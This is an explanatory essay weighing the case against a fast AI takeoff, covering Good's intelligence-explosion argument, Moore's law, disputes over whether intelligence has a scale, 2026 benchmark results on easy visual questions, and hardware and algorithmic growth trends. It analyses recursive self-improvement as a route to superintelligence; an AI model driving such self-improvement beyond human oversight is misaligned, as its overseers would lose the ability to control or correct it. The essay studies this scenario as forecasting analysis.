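# Does Moore's law or any exponential trend limit machine intelligence? The case against fast takeoff examined

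## Fast takeoff, exponential growth and Moore's law

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect it disagree about how long it would take to develop from roughly human-level AI. If it took days, months or about a year, that would count as a fast takeoff. The main reason for expecting one is that AI could take over the work of improving AI. The main objections concern growth. Some sceptics hold that intelligence is not the kind of thing that can grow exponentially. Others hold that Moore's law, the exponential trend in computer chips, is running out or never applied to AI. Some who expect a fast takeoff cite Moore's law as evidence that rapid progress will continue.

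### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, put the case for an explosion in a few lines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote of "ultraintelligent" machines, which are near enough what people now call superintelligence. In steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
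2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same again, and so could their successors.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 4 unstated. Ord (2026) states it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: each AI builds the next, which is also better at AI research.

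The first three steps are fairly solid. If people built the machine and it designs better than they do, it should be able to improve on itself, provided that a better design exists. The problems start at step 5, because repeated improvement need not be rapid or add up to much. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the next 2.5% better, and so on without end. No machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. This example assumes that "10% better" means something, which some sceptics deny.

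Good gave no figure for the size of a step or the time it takes. The closest he came was a guess that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one at double the price would probably be ultraintelligent. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen. His guess that it would be a very large artificial neural network that learns partly from positive and negative reinforcement has held up better.

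In the loop in steps 3 and 4, now called recursive self-improvement, AI helps build its successor, which then helps build the next. Ord uses the term broadly. It covers full automation as well as cases where humans still do almost all the work, and it includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Parts of the loop have existed for years. Ord's examples include AI that found better training algorithms in 2016, AI that found a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022, and AI that helps write the code of new AI systems. So a person can accept that recursive self-improvement has begun but deny that an explosion will follow, or expect the explosion to take ten years rather than one.

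### The shapes that growth can take

How much each round of the loop adds, and how long the round takes, decide the shape of the curve. Five quantities that all start at 1 give an idea of the range:

| Growth | Rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 1 every year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Exponential | doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 |
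| Super-exponential | grows 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 8-fold, and so on | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 36 quadrillion |
| Singular | doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and so on | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | infinite | no value |
| S-shaped | almost doubles every year at first, levels off at 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 14 | 91 |

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, and the percentage can be anything, although in everyday speech "exponential" just means fast. Savings at 1% interest grow exponentially and take about 70 years to double. A quantity that doubles every week also grows exponentially, and in a year it increases by a factor of more than four quadrillion. So even proof that AI could improve only exponentially would not rule out a fast takeoff, because the speed would depend on the doubling time.

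Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises without limit, so that it overtakes every exponential. Singular growth is the special case that would reach infinity at a finite date if its equation held throughout. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do that; the modellers claim only that such an equation might fit for a while and then break down.

Early data are a poor guide to which curve a quantity is following. In year 2 the singular quantity is the smallest of the five, but by year 4 it is well above the others. The S-shaped quantity is hard to tell from the exponential for the first three years, and many apparent exponentials turn out to be the lower part of an S-curve.

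### What Moore's law counts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components lowers the cost of each one until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This optimal number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain". His forecast rested on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of it.

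Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, traced the smooth exponential to three different kinds of progress. Annual doubling since 1959 meant a rise of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant giving less of the surface to wiring and isolation and more to working components. That source was nearly exhausted, and Moore expected at most another factor of four from it. He therefore predicted that the pace would slow by the end of the decade to a doubling about every two years, the figure that people now attach to Moore's law.

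The revised trend lasted. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, or one doubling every 2.03 years. On an ordinary chart a metre tall, the 1971 figure would sit about 40 nanometres above the axis, too little to see. Engineers therefore plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as long as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. On that scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate, linear growth as a curve that flattens, and super-exponential growth as a curve that steepens. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out that Moore drew his original 1965 graph this way.

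A logarithmic scale can also make severe downturns look mild. In *Keynote Transcript*, a talk to chip engineers, Moore (2003) remarked that the dips in the industry's revenue curve did not look so severe on such a scale. Yet Intel had to cut a third of its workforce in 1974 and again in 1984 and 1985.

None of this measures speed, let alone intelligence. In the 2003 talk, Moore attributed the popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, to a colleague at Intel who had converted transistor counts into processor performance. People often confuse the two. The computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, took Moore's law to imply that computing resources double every 1.5 years. The confusion mattered little while smaller transistors were also faster. That stopped in the mid-2000s, when chips could no longer shed the extra heat, as the technology blog Soft Machines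 explains in *Moore's Law, past and future*. Transistor counts kept climbing, but growth in raw computing power slowed. The same post notes that the name is also used more loosely, for the idea that technology in general accelerates.

### Three readings of a trend

We assume here that the record of doubling every two years is accurate. People draw three different conclusions from such a record, and often switch between them without noticing.

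The data establish only that transistor counts did grow at this rate. Moore's law is not a law of nature but an observation about the past of one technology.

A bolder conclusion is that growth will be at least this fast from now on. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of superintelligence rely on this kind of extrapolation. Moore, however, told engineers in 2003 that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever". He recalled once jokingly extrapolating the growth of silicon wafers to a diameter he remembered as 56 inches. The original forecast was even larger, and no such wafers were ever built. The case for a minimum rate of growth has some support, since chip makers adopted the trend as a target and spent what it took to meet it. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the growth then depends on spending and engineering, which can fail.

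The remaining conclusion is that growth can be no faster than the trend. The argument that Moore's law limits machine intelligence depends on this conclusion, which has rather little historical support. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly added more progress than another century at the earlier rate would have brought. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a fuller count, covers 38 trends, 15 of which had at least one jump that large. The researchers looked for cases where a jump seemed likely, so the share among technologies in general is surely lower, but these cases show that progress can jump above an earlier trend. Chips are a milder example. Moore had expected the shrinking of components to slow down, but the time between generations fell from three years to two.

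Human engineers produced the Moore's law trend. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff asked what would happen if AI did the research, running on the very computers it was improving. Hutter quotes the reasoning. If computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' working time, and the researchers themselves run twice as fast after each doubling, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. This is the singular row of the table. Hutter observes that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown through acceleration. The schedule is not realistic, because chip development also has to wait for factories and experiments, which do not speed up just because the designers think faster. Still, we can't infer the top speed of AI researchers from the pace that human researchers kept up for fifty years.

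### Inputs, scores and intelligence

Trends in AI also measure different things. Some track inputs, such as chips, money, data, research, or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Growth in these inputs does not produce equal growth in progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online assessment, treats engineering as only a part of research labour. In its account, labour and computing power for experiments together produce better algorithms, which combine with larger training runs and more data to produce better AI. Speeding up one of these steps therefore speeds up overall progress by a smaller amount.

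Other trends track benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Researchers also combine many benchmarks statistically into a single capability index, or estimate a model's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The critic Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that benchmarks favour problems whose answers a program can check, and that developers train models on the same kind of problem. Scores in mathematics and coding could then rise a long way while the judgement needed for research lags behind. Salvaggio accepts that the gains are real but doubts how far they generalise.

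Then there is intelligence itself, on which nobody has an agreed definition. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, for whom intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so that a long list of skills proves little without knowing what it cost to acquire them. Hutter adds a distinction between an explosion of speed and one of intelligence. Run the same mind a thousand times faster and it will finish in a day what used to take almost three years, but it is the same mind. If a whole simulated society sped up uniformly, it is not clear that its members would notice anything. (People outside, who have to deal with three years of work arriving every day, may find the distinction less comforting.)

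Moore's law describes transistor counts, which are one input to machine intelligence. Most charts of AI progress show test scores, and Good's argument is about intelligence itself. A slowdown in chip progress implies a ceiling on machine intelligence only if intelligence depends on transistor counts in some fixed way and neither better algorithms nor more money can make up the difference.

### Four views of fast takeoff

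Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, denies that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. If he is right, there is no single quantity of intelligence that could grow exponentially.

Writers on AI use Moore's law to argue opposite cases. Kurzweil extrapolates the trend in computing to superintelligence, while sceptics such as the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argue that the hardware gains behind AI are nearly exhausted.

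Good and Solomonoff were among the first to suggest that self-improvement could make machine intelligence grow faster than any fixed exponential. Later researchers, including Tom Davidson, model this feedback loop with equations and ask under what conditions it speeds up.

The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the computer scientist Toby Walsh and Chollet have argued against them that each advance makes the next one harder, so better researchers may be needed just to keep progress steady. This conflicts with Good's argument less directly than it seems to, because someone can agree that the problems keep getting harder and still expect a fast takeoff if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty does.

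## The view that intelligence has no scale and so cannot grow exponentially

### Kelly's essay

In April 2017 the online magazine Backchannel published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay in which Kelly attacked the belief that AI will soon become smarter than people and take over. In his view the belief rested on five assumptions with no evidence behind them, and he set a counter-claim against each:

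| Assumption that Kelly attacks | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either |
| People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other materials |
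| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Only the top row is about growth. Kelly's claims about limits and about progress would matter just as much if intelligence had a scale.

Kelly objects to the way people picture intelligence as a line from small animals to geniuses and then extend it. He likens this to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish below reptiles and reptiles below humans. Every living species has been evolving for equally long, and Kelly sees no better evidence for a ladder of minds. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet its mind is much weaker than ours in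 many other respects. Kelly expects AI to bring a great variety of new minds, each stronger than ours in some ways and weaker in others. He compares this to the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared, rather than to a nuclear explosion.

Kelly also asked "a lot of AI experts" for evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially, that is, doubling at regular intervals. He reported that they all agreed there were no metrics for intelligence and that "it wasn't working that way". Ray Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels. He said each new level requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithmic complexity, so exponential progress in these inputs adds levels only linearly. Kelly concluded that effort was growing exponentially but output was not.

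This evidence is thin because Kelly names none of the experts except Kurzweil, and their two answers are hard to reconcile. Without metrics, it is hard to see how anyone could know that growth is not exponential. Kurzweil's reply is more useful because it gives a unit, the level. It also shows that someone can forecast very capable AI without assuming exponential output. In the same message, Kurzweil said that his date of 2029 still looked comfortable, since AI was not many levels short of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most of our higher thinking.

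### Strange intelligence

The strongest current version of the view is in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026). The paper treats intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Intelligence is more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments. No finite system could achieve every goal in every environment, so generality comes in degrees, along a vast number of dimensions.

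To measure intelligence with one number, someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each kind counts, score a system on all of them and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not deny that this is possible, but they argue that there are too many ways to do it. If a system's intelligence is 3.56 under Model X, it will be very different under some Model Y that is about as plausible, and nothing in the system determines which model is right.

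IQ does not solve the problem. Skill at IQ-test puzzles may correlate with a broader set of abilities, but at best only among humans. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it obvious that this does not establish human-level intelligence. They argue that AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some respects, subhuman in others, and prone to errors that few people would make.

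On this view, a graph of intelligence over time must plot intelligence on its vertical axis, so without a linear ordering of minds "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more careful than Kelly in what they deny. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, whereas they accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible metric. Part of their case also depends on how weakly different abilities correlate, which is an empirical question. If systems that were better at one thing were nearly always better at everything else, a single number would lose little information.

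Sceptics can also read too much into a machine's mistakes. A system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people fall for optical illusions, and we don't treat those as evidence against human intelligence in general.

### Humanity's First Exam

Blind spots of this kind were still easy to find in late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. (The first author is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not Kevin Kelly.) In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wanted questions that need only common sense or a good look, and on which failure by a leading model would seem absurd. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four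 tries. Each original question has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

The exam has an ordinary score and a much stricter one. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that, under the stricter score, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly four times, for 16 right answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the stricter score with 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

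Astra's mistakes seem to be concentrated in a few families. It was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across families, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of them.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The main kinds, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). This is partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, but the models must still have missed those questions roughly twice as often as the others. Letting the models reason for longer also helped far less with images than with text.

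The scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models. So although the exam is good evidence that models' abilities are uneven, it is poor evidence that an ordinary person would outscore the best of them.

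Other tests have found much wider gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results on *ActiveVision*, a set of 85 visual problems such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 10.6%. Newer models still have this weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. One question in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from the AI company Elorian, shows a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra answered no on all three attempts, as did two other leading models.

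The same GPT-6 Astra beats most people at working out the rules of games it has never seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in a benchmark of such games. Its score on the benchmark depended on the software setup, at 62.7% with one and 99.9% with another that let it reuse its earlier reasoning.

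### The argument step by step

Written out as premises, the argument from the missing scale to the missing explosion looks like this:

1. Only a quantity can grow exponentially.
2. Intelligence is not a quantity.
3. So intelligence does not grow exponentially.
4. So there will be no intelligence explosion.

Step 1 is true, and it requires more than a ranking of minds. Something can double only if one amount of it can be twice another. The finishing order of a race shows who beat whom, but not whether one runner took twice as long as another. A scale with equal steps is not enough either. A temperature of 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the point where water freezes. So even if someone showed that all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent, that would not justify saying that intelligence had doubled.

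Whether step 2 holds depends on what counts as a quantity, because there are ways to give intelligence a number. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence, roughly, as its total performance on all possible problems, with simpler problems counting for more. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel observes on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective that every human would score pretty low by this definition, because people are really bad at most possible problems, such as picking out the two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. A sceptic can fairly answer that this is not what anyone meant by intelligence. There is still good evidence for a weaker claim, that intelligence can be given many different numbers and no fact makes one of them the right one.

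Step 3 then follows, but in the odd sense that "intelligence is growing exponentially" would be incomplete rather than false. It would be like saying that Paris is twice Lyon without specifying people, area or rent. Particular abilities can still grow exponentially, since many of them have units, such as pages read per hour or digits held in memory.

Step 4 does not follow without a further premise, that an explosion must consist of exponential growth in one quantity of intelligence. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not require this, since one can check whether a machine surpasses people in each activity without adding up the results.

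### Superiority without a common scale

Suppose intelligence consists of ten abilities, and nobody agrees on how much each one counts. The best human scores 50 on every ability, and an AI system scores 60. With any positive weights, the system has the higher weighted total, because it leads by 10 points times the weight on each ability. This is true even if humour counts a thousand times as much as mathematics. The system also stays ahead if any of the ten scales is stretched or squeezed, as long as a higher score still means a better performance.

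This system is superior to every human, and establishing that doesn't require a common scale. But how far ahead it is overall depends on the weights and units.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the point with the example of a baseball center fielder, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit hard. Every major league center fielder is vastly better at the position than the post's author, because each is far better at every one of these skills. The post adds that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's counter-claims were true, because it would only have to outperform us, not be like us or unlimited.

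A reader commented below the post that people know the component skills of center field but may not understand those of intelligence as well. This is a fair point, since a system might do better on all ten abilities on some list and worse on an eleventh that nobody thought to test. That makes superiority harder to prove, but the concept still has meaning.

Hoel objects to the example on different grounds. He accepts that a superintelligence can be defined but denies that anyone could build one. According to the mathematical "No Free Lunch" theorems, an algorithm that performs better on one class of problems must perform worse on another. Because the theorems cover every possible problem, likely or not, Hoel does not rely on them directly but argues for a looser principle of the same kind, using an analogy from biology. He argues that no organism could be fitter than every existing species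 in each species' own environment, because it would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Kelly makes a similar argument about engineering, that a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a machine specialised for it.

One of Hoel's readers replied, correctly it seems to us, that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that no theorem prevented this. Trade-offs constrain only a system that is already as good as it could possibly be, and humans may be far from that point. Hoel later added a note that individual AI agents now do very well across many tasks and that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

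Now change the example. The system still scores 60 on eight of the abilities, but on the remaining two it scores only 20. The best human scores 50 on everything, as before. Who is ahead depends on how one combines the scores:

| Way of combining the scores | System | Best human |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with 10% of the weight on the two weak abilities | 56 | 50 |
| Average, with all ten abilities counting equally | 52 | 50 |
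| Average, with 30% of the weight on the two weak abilities | 48 | 50 |
| Geometric mean, with all ten abilities counting equally | 48 | 50 |

A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. With the same weights, it reverses the ranking given by the ordinary average.

The objection fully applies to this system. There is no fact about whether it or the person is smarter overall, and if it improved gradually, there was no particular day on which it reached human level. Its overall intelligence also has no growth rate. The same is true of the models of 2026 and of any later system that still has a few marked weaknesses.

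Comparing an AI system with its successor is often easier than comparing it with a human. Suppose the successor scores 70 on the eight strong abilities and 40 on the two weak ones. It still loses to the human on two abilities, so whether it is more intelligent overall depends on how the abilities are weighted. But it beats its predecessor on all ten. Each system in a long series could improve on the last in this way, even while philosophers still disagreed about when the series had overtaken humanity.

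### What an explosion would need

The philosopher David Chalmers analysed Good's argument at length in *The Singularity* and later replied to 26 commentaries on it. In the reply, he defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems. This definition does not mention exponential growth, but a follower of Kelly could still object to the phrase "more intelligent".

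*The singularity overview and framework* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) summarises Chalmers's reply to this objection. His argument needs only that machines have some self-amplifying capacity that correlates with others people care about, whether or not anything deserves to be called general intelligence. The ability to do science is one candidate, and for Good's loop the obvious one is the ability to do AI research.

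A sceptic should therefore ask whether AI research depends on the two skills in which the system is weak. If it does, people have to fill the gap, and the loop cannot run much faster than they work. If it doesn't, the loop can run at full speed even if the system still miscounts coffee mugs.

Most AI research consists of reading, mathematics, programming and running experiments, so trouble with pictures probably wouldn't slow it much. Unreliability could slow it more. Rojas points out that a model which is right 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most tasks that have many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with no checking, has less than an even chance of completing a 23-step task, and research tasks usually have far more steps than that. But a system can test its code, notice a failure and try again, and the 97% comes from questions that the researchers chose because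 they were troublesome.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel can object most strongly to the correlation that Chalmers requires. A person who is good at science is usually at least passable at seeing, counting and finding the way home. An AI can be good at some of these things and bad at others, so explosive growth in its research ability need not bring similar growth in all its other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI with extraordinary strengths and real deficits is much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything.

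But for AI, poor eyesight is itself a research problem. A system that was vastly better than people at AI research could work on its own weak abilities, or on those of its successor, using benchmarks to find them. It might not succeed, since some abilities may need a body or data that takes years to collect. Still, the weaknesses of AI systems in 2026 are a poor guide to those of a system improved in this way.

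Kelly's comparison with the industrial revolution weakens his argument here. He writes that machines as a class can outdo people at running, lifting and precise cutting, yet after 200 years no single machine can beat an average human at every physical task. That is true, but the industrial revolution still happened, and people could recognize it without measuring physical ability on a single scale.

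The speed of a takeoff is measured in calendar time, so it does not require a scale of intelligence either. The CITP post predicts that machines will overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than at a single point in time, but "gradually" could mean over forty years or over ten months. The start and end of a takeoff are less clear. "Roughly human-level" is a poor description of a system whose abilities are very uneven, and people could argue for some time about when it applied. The end is a little clearer, because one can define "far exceeds" without a unit of intelligence, for instance as doing in an hour what takes the best human team a year.

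### Why the objection cuts both ways

If intelligence has no scale, it does not grow exponentially, but it also does not grow linearly or slowly, or approach a ceiling. Kelly says there is no single metric, but he also says that AIs are not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. Denying that growth rate requires a scale just as much as asserting it does. He also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum of intelligence, and "maximum" has a clear meaning only within a single dimension.

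Without a scale for intelligence, the claim that self-improvement will level off because each step brings half the gain of the last is as meaningless as the claim that each machine will be twice as good as the one before.

At the end of the essay, Kelly allows that he could be wrong and that people might one day discover a universal metric for intelligence. He thinks a superhuman AI is highly unlikely but not impossible. The lack of a metric doesn't justify "highly unlikely", though. Without a metric, we can't argue for an explosion by extrapolating a curve labelled "intelligence", or against one with any argument that relies on the same label.

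Either side can restore its argument by choosing something measurable, such as the time horizon of the tasks a model can complete or the computing power needed to reach a given score. A sceptic may then find that growth is slow, but the claim will be about that measure, and another reasonable measure of the same systems may give a curve of a different shape.

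## The appeal to Moore's law, and what has driven AI progress

Moore's law is appealing partly because people can count transistors without defining intelligence. Ray Kurzweil used the trend to forecast human-level and then superhuman machines. Some sceptics answer that computing power is not a measure of intelligence. Others accept that AI has depended on better chips and conclude that progress will stall when chips stop improving.

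### Kurzweil's extrapolation

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay from 2001, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy in each year since about 1900. The curve runs through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to silicon chips. Kurzweil therefore treated Moore's law as one stretch of a longer trend, and he expected a sixth technology to continue it once chips reached their limits. He also thought the trend was speeding up, from a doubling every three years before 1950 to a doubling every year by 2000. The forecast then goes like this:

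1. A human brain performs about 20 million billion calculations per second.
2. $1,000 will buy that much computing power in about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined in about 2049.
3. Brain scans will show how the brain organises its calculations, and engineers will copy this into software.
4. Machines will therefore match people, in 2029 by Kurzweil's reckoning, and then leave them behind, because hardware keeps improving and brains do not.

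Step 2 was too optimistic. Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, imply that the average $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 175 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil projected for 2023. It isn't clear what should count as one "calculation" in a brain, but that ambiguity would have to account for a large gap. Step 3 turned out to be unnecessary, since language models learned from text rather than brain scans.

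The hardware came later than predicted and the software came from a different source, but the forecast of 2029 looks less fanciful now than it did in 2001. Developers made up for the missing hardware by spending billions of dollars rather than $1,000, and by finding better algorithms. Even if the forecast turns out nearly right, it will be weak support for the method behind it, because the reasoning was wrong.

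### Ten billion times the computing power

Another post in Princeton CITP's series on the singularity draws the opposite lesson from the same trend. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for several decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold gain. The post's author considers this a big deal but argues that it did not fundamentally change human existence and that its effects on society and the economy came gradually. People have to find ways to turn computing power into things they value, such as health, and each further doubling helps less, so health improves more like a savings account at 1% interest than like Moore's law.

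This is a good objection to treating growth in computing power as growth in what computers can do for people, but it is weaker as evidence about fast takeoff. At 60% a year, a ten-billion-fold gain in computing power takes about 50 years, and for most of that time a person had to think of each new use for a computer and write the program for it. The supply of capable people therefore limited how fast added computing power could lead to new uses. AI that did research itself would loosen that limit, which is the situation Good had in mind.

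### The slowdown of Moore's law

The other sceptical argument depends on Moore's law slowing down, and it is. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company's new chip generations were arriving about every two and a half years rather than every two. Record transistor counts kept rising after that, partly because some chips combined more than one piece of silicon. By Nvidia's own figures, its H100 chip of 2022 has 80 billion transistors and its Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion, a faster increase than Moore's law predicts. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon side by side, each with only 30% more transistors than the H100. Joining two pieces does little to make a transistor cheaper, and Moore's original argument was about the cost per component.

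Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, made this slowdown part of a broader argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can, which Dettmers insists must include physical work.) He starts from the point that computation is physical. A chip has to move data to where the arithmetic happens, and the resources needed to move it rise steeply with distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper much faster than memory, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Designers could easily add far more arithmetic circuits, but the memory could not supply them with data.

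Dettmers also argues that, as a general rule, linear progress needs exponential resources. For years this did little to slow AI, because GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, were improving exponentially, so developers could get linear gains at roughly linear cost. Dettmers thinks GPU performance per dollar peaked in about 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once. One such feature is arithmetic with shorter numbers. A chip can do about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and twice as many again with 4-bit numbers, but designers can't keep halving the length for long.

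If that is right, steady progress now takes exponentially growing amounts of money. In December 2025 Dettmers estimated that this could continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years". He doubts that a superintelligence could get around the problem, because he thinks GPUs and the transformer, the network design behind most language models, have little room left for improvement.

### How well the argument holds up

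The 2018 date is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Lower-precision number formats can't explain the gain, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one. Some of the gain came from other one-off features on Dettmers's list, but much of it came after 2018. The GB300 delivers about 3.6 times the performance per dollar of the A100, which came out in 2020.

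Across all the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. That is slightly faster than doubling every two years. But until the middle of 2024 it grew by only 6% a year, and someone looking at the data then might well have sided with Dettmers. Then buyers switched to Blackwell chips, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year.

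Dettmers could reasonably reply that Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and that memory can't keep up with those speeds. But Epoch AI separately reports in *Our latest work* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. This suggests that the extra arithmetic is useful, because if memory were cancelling out the gains, one would expect the capacity to run agents to grow more slowly than computing capacity.

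Within a week of Dettmers's essay, Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI published a reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the hardware constraints are real but argues that AI is far from reaching them. State-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and the share is often below 10% when people use the finished models. Fu also points out that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so their performance did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

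Using the idle 80% of the chips' capacity would also be a one-off gain. Even perfect use would make training only five times as efficient, about what four years of chip improvement at 49% a year would deliver. But the potential gain still weakens Dettmers's claim that AI could do little to help. Much of the waste comes from inefficient kernels, the low-level programs that run on a GPU. *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 podcast about the two essays, made the point that AI agents had become useful even for writing kernels.

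One of Dettmers's two years has now passed. As of November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows its capability index still rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) came out. So AI has not stalled, but Dettmers could still be right about chips, because the progress may have come from something else.

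### Three sources of AI progress

How much training compute a developer has depends on how much it spends and on how much computing power each dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency then determines how far the compute goes. The table gives the latest growth rates, along with what each would add up to if it somehow continued for ten years:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|
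| Transistors per chip under Moore's law, for comparison | 1.41× | 32 |
| Chip performance per dollar, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49× | 54 |
| Total spending on AI chips, 2024 to 2025 | 1.63× | 130 |
| Cost of training a leading model, since 2020 | 3.5× | 280,000 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 6× | 60 million |

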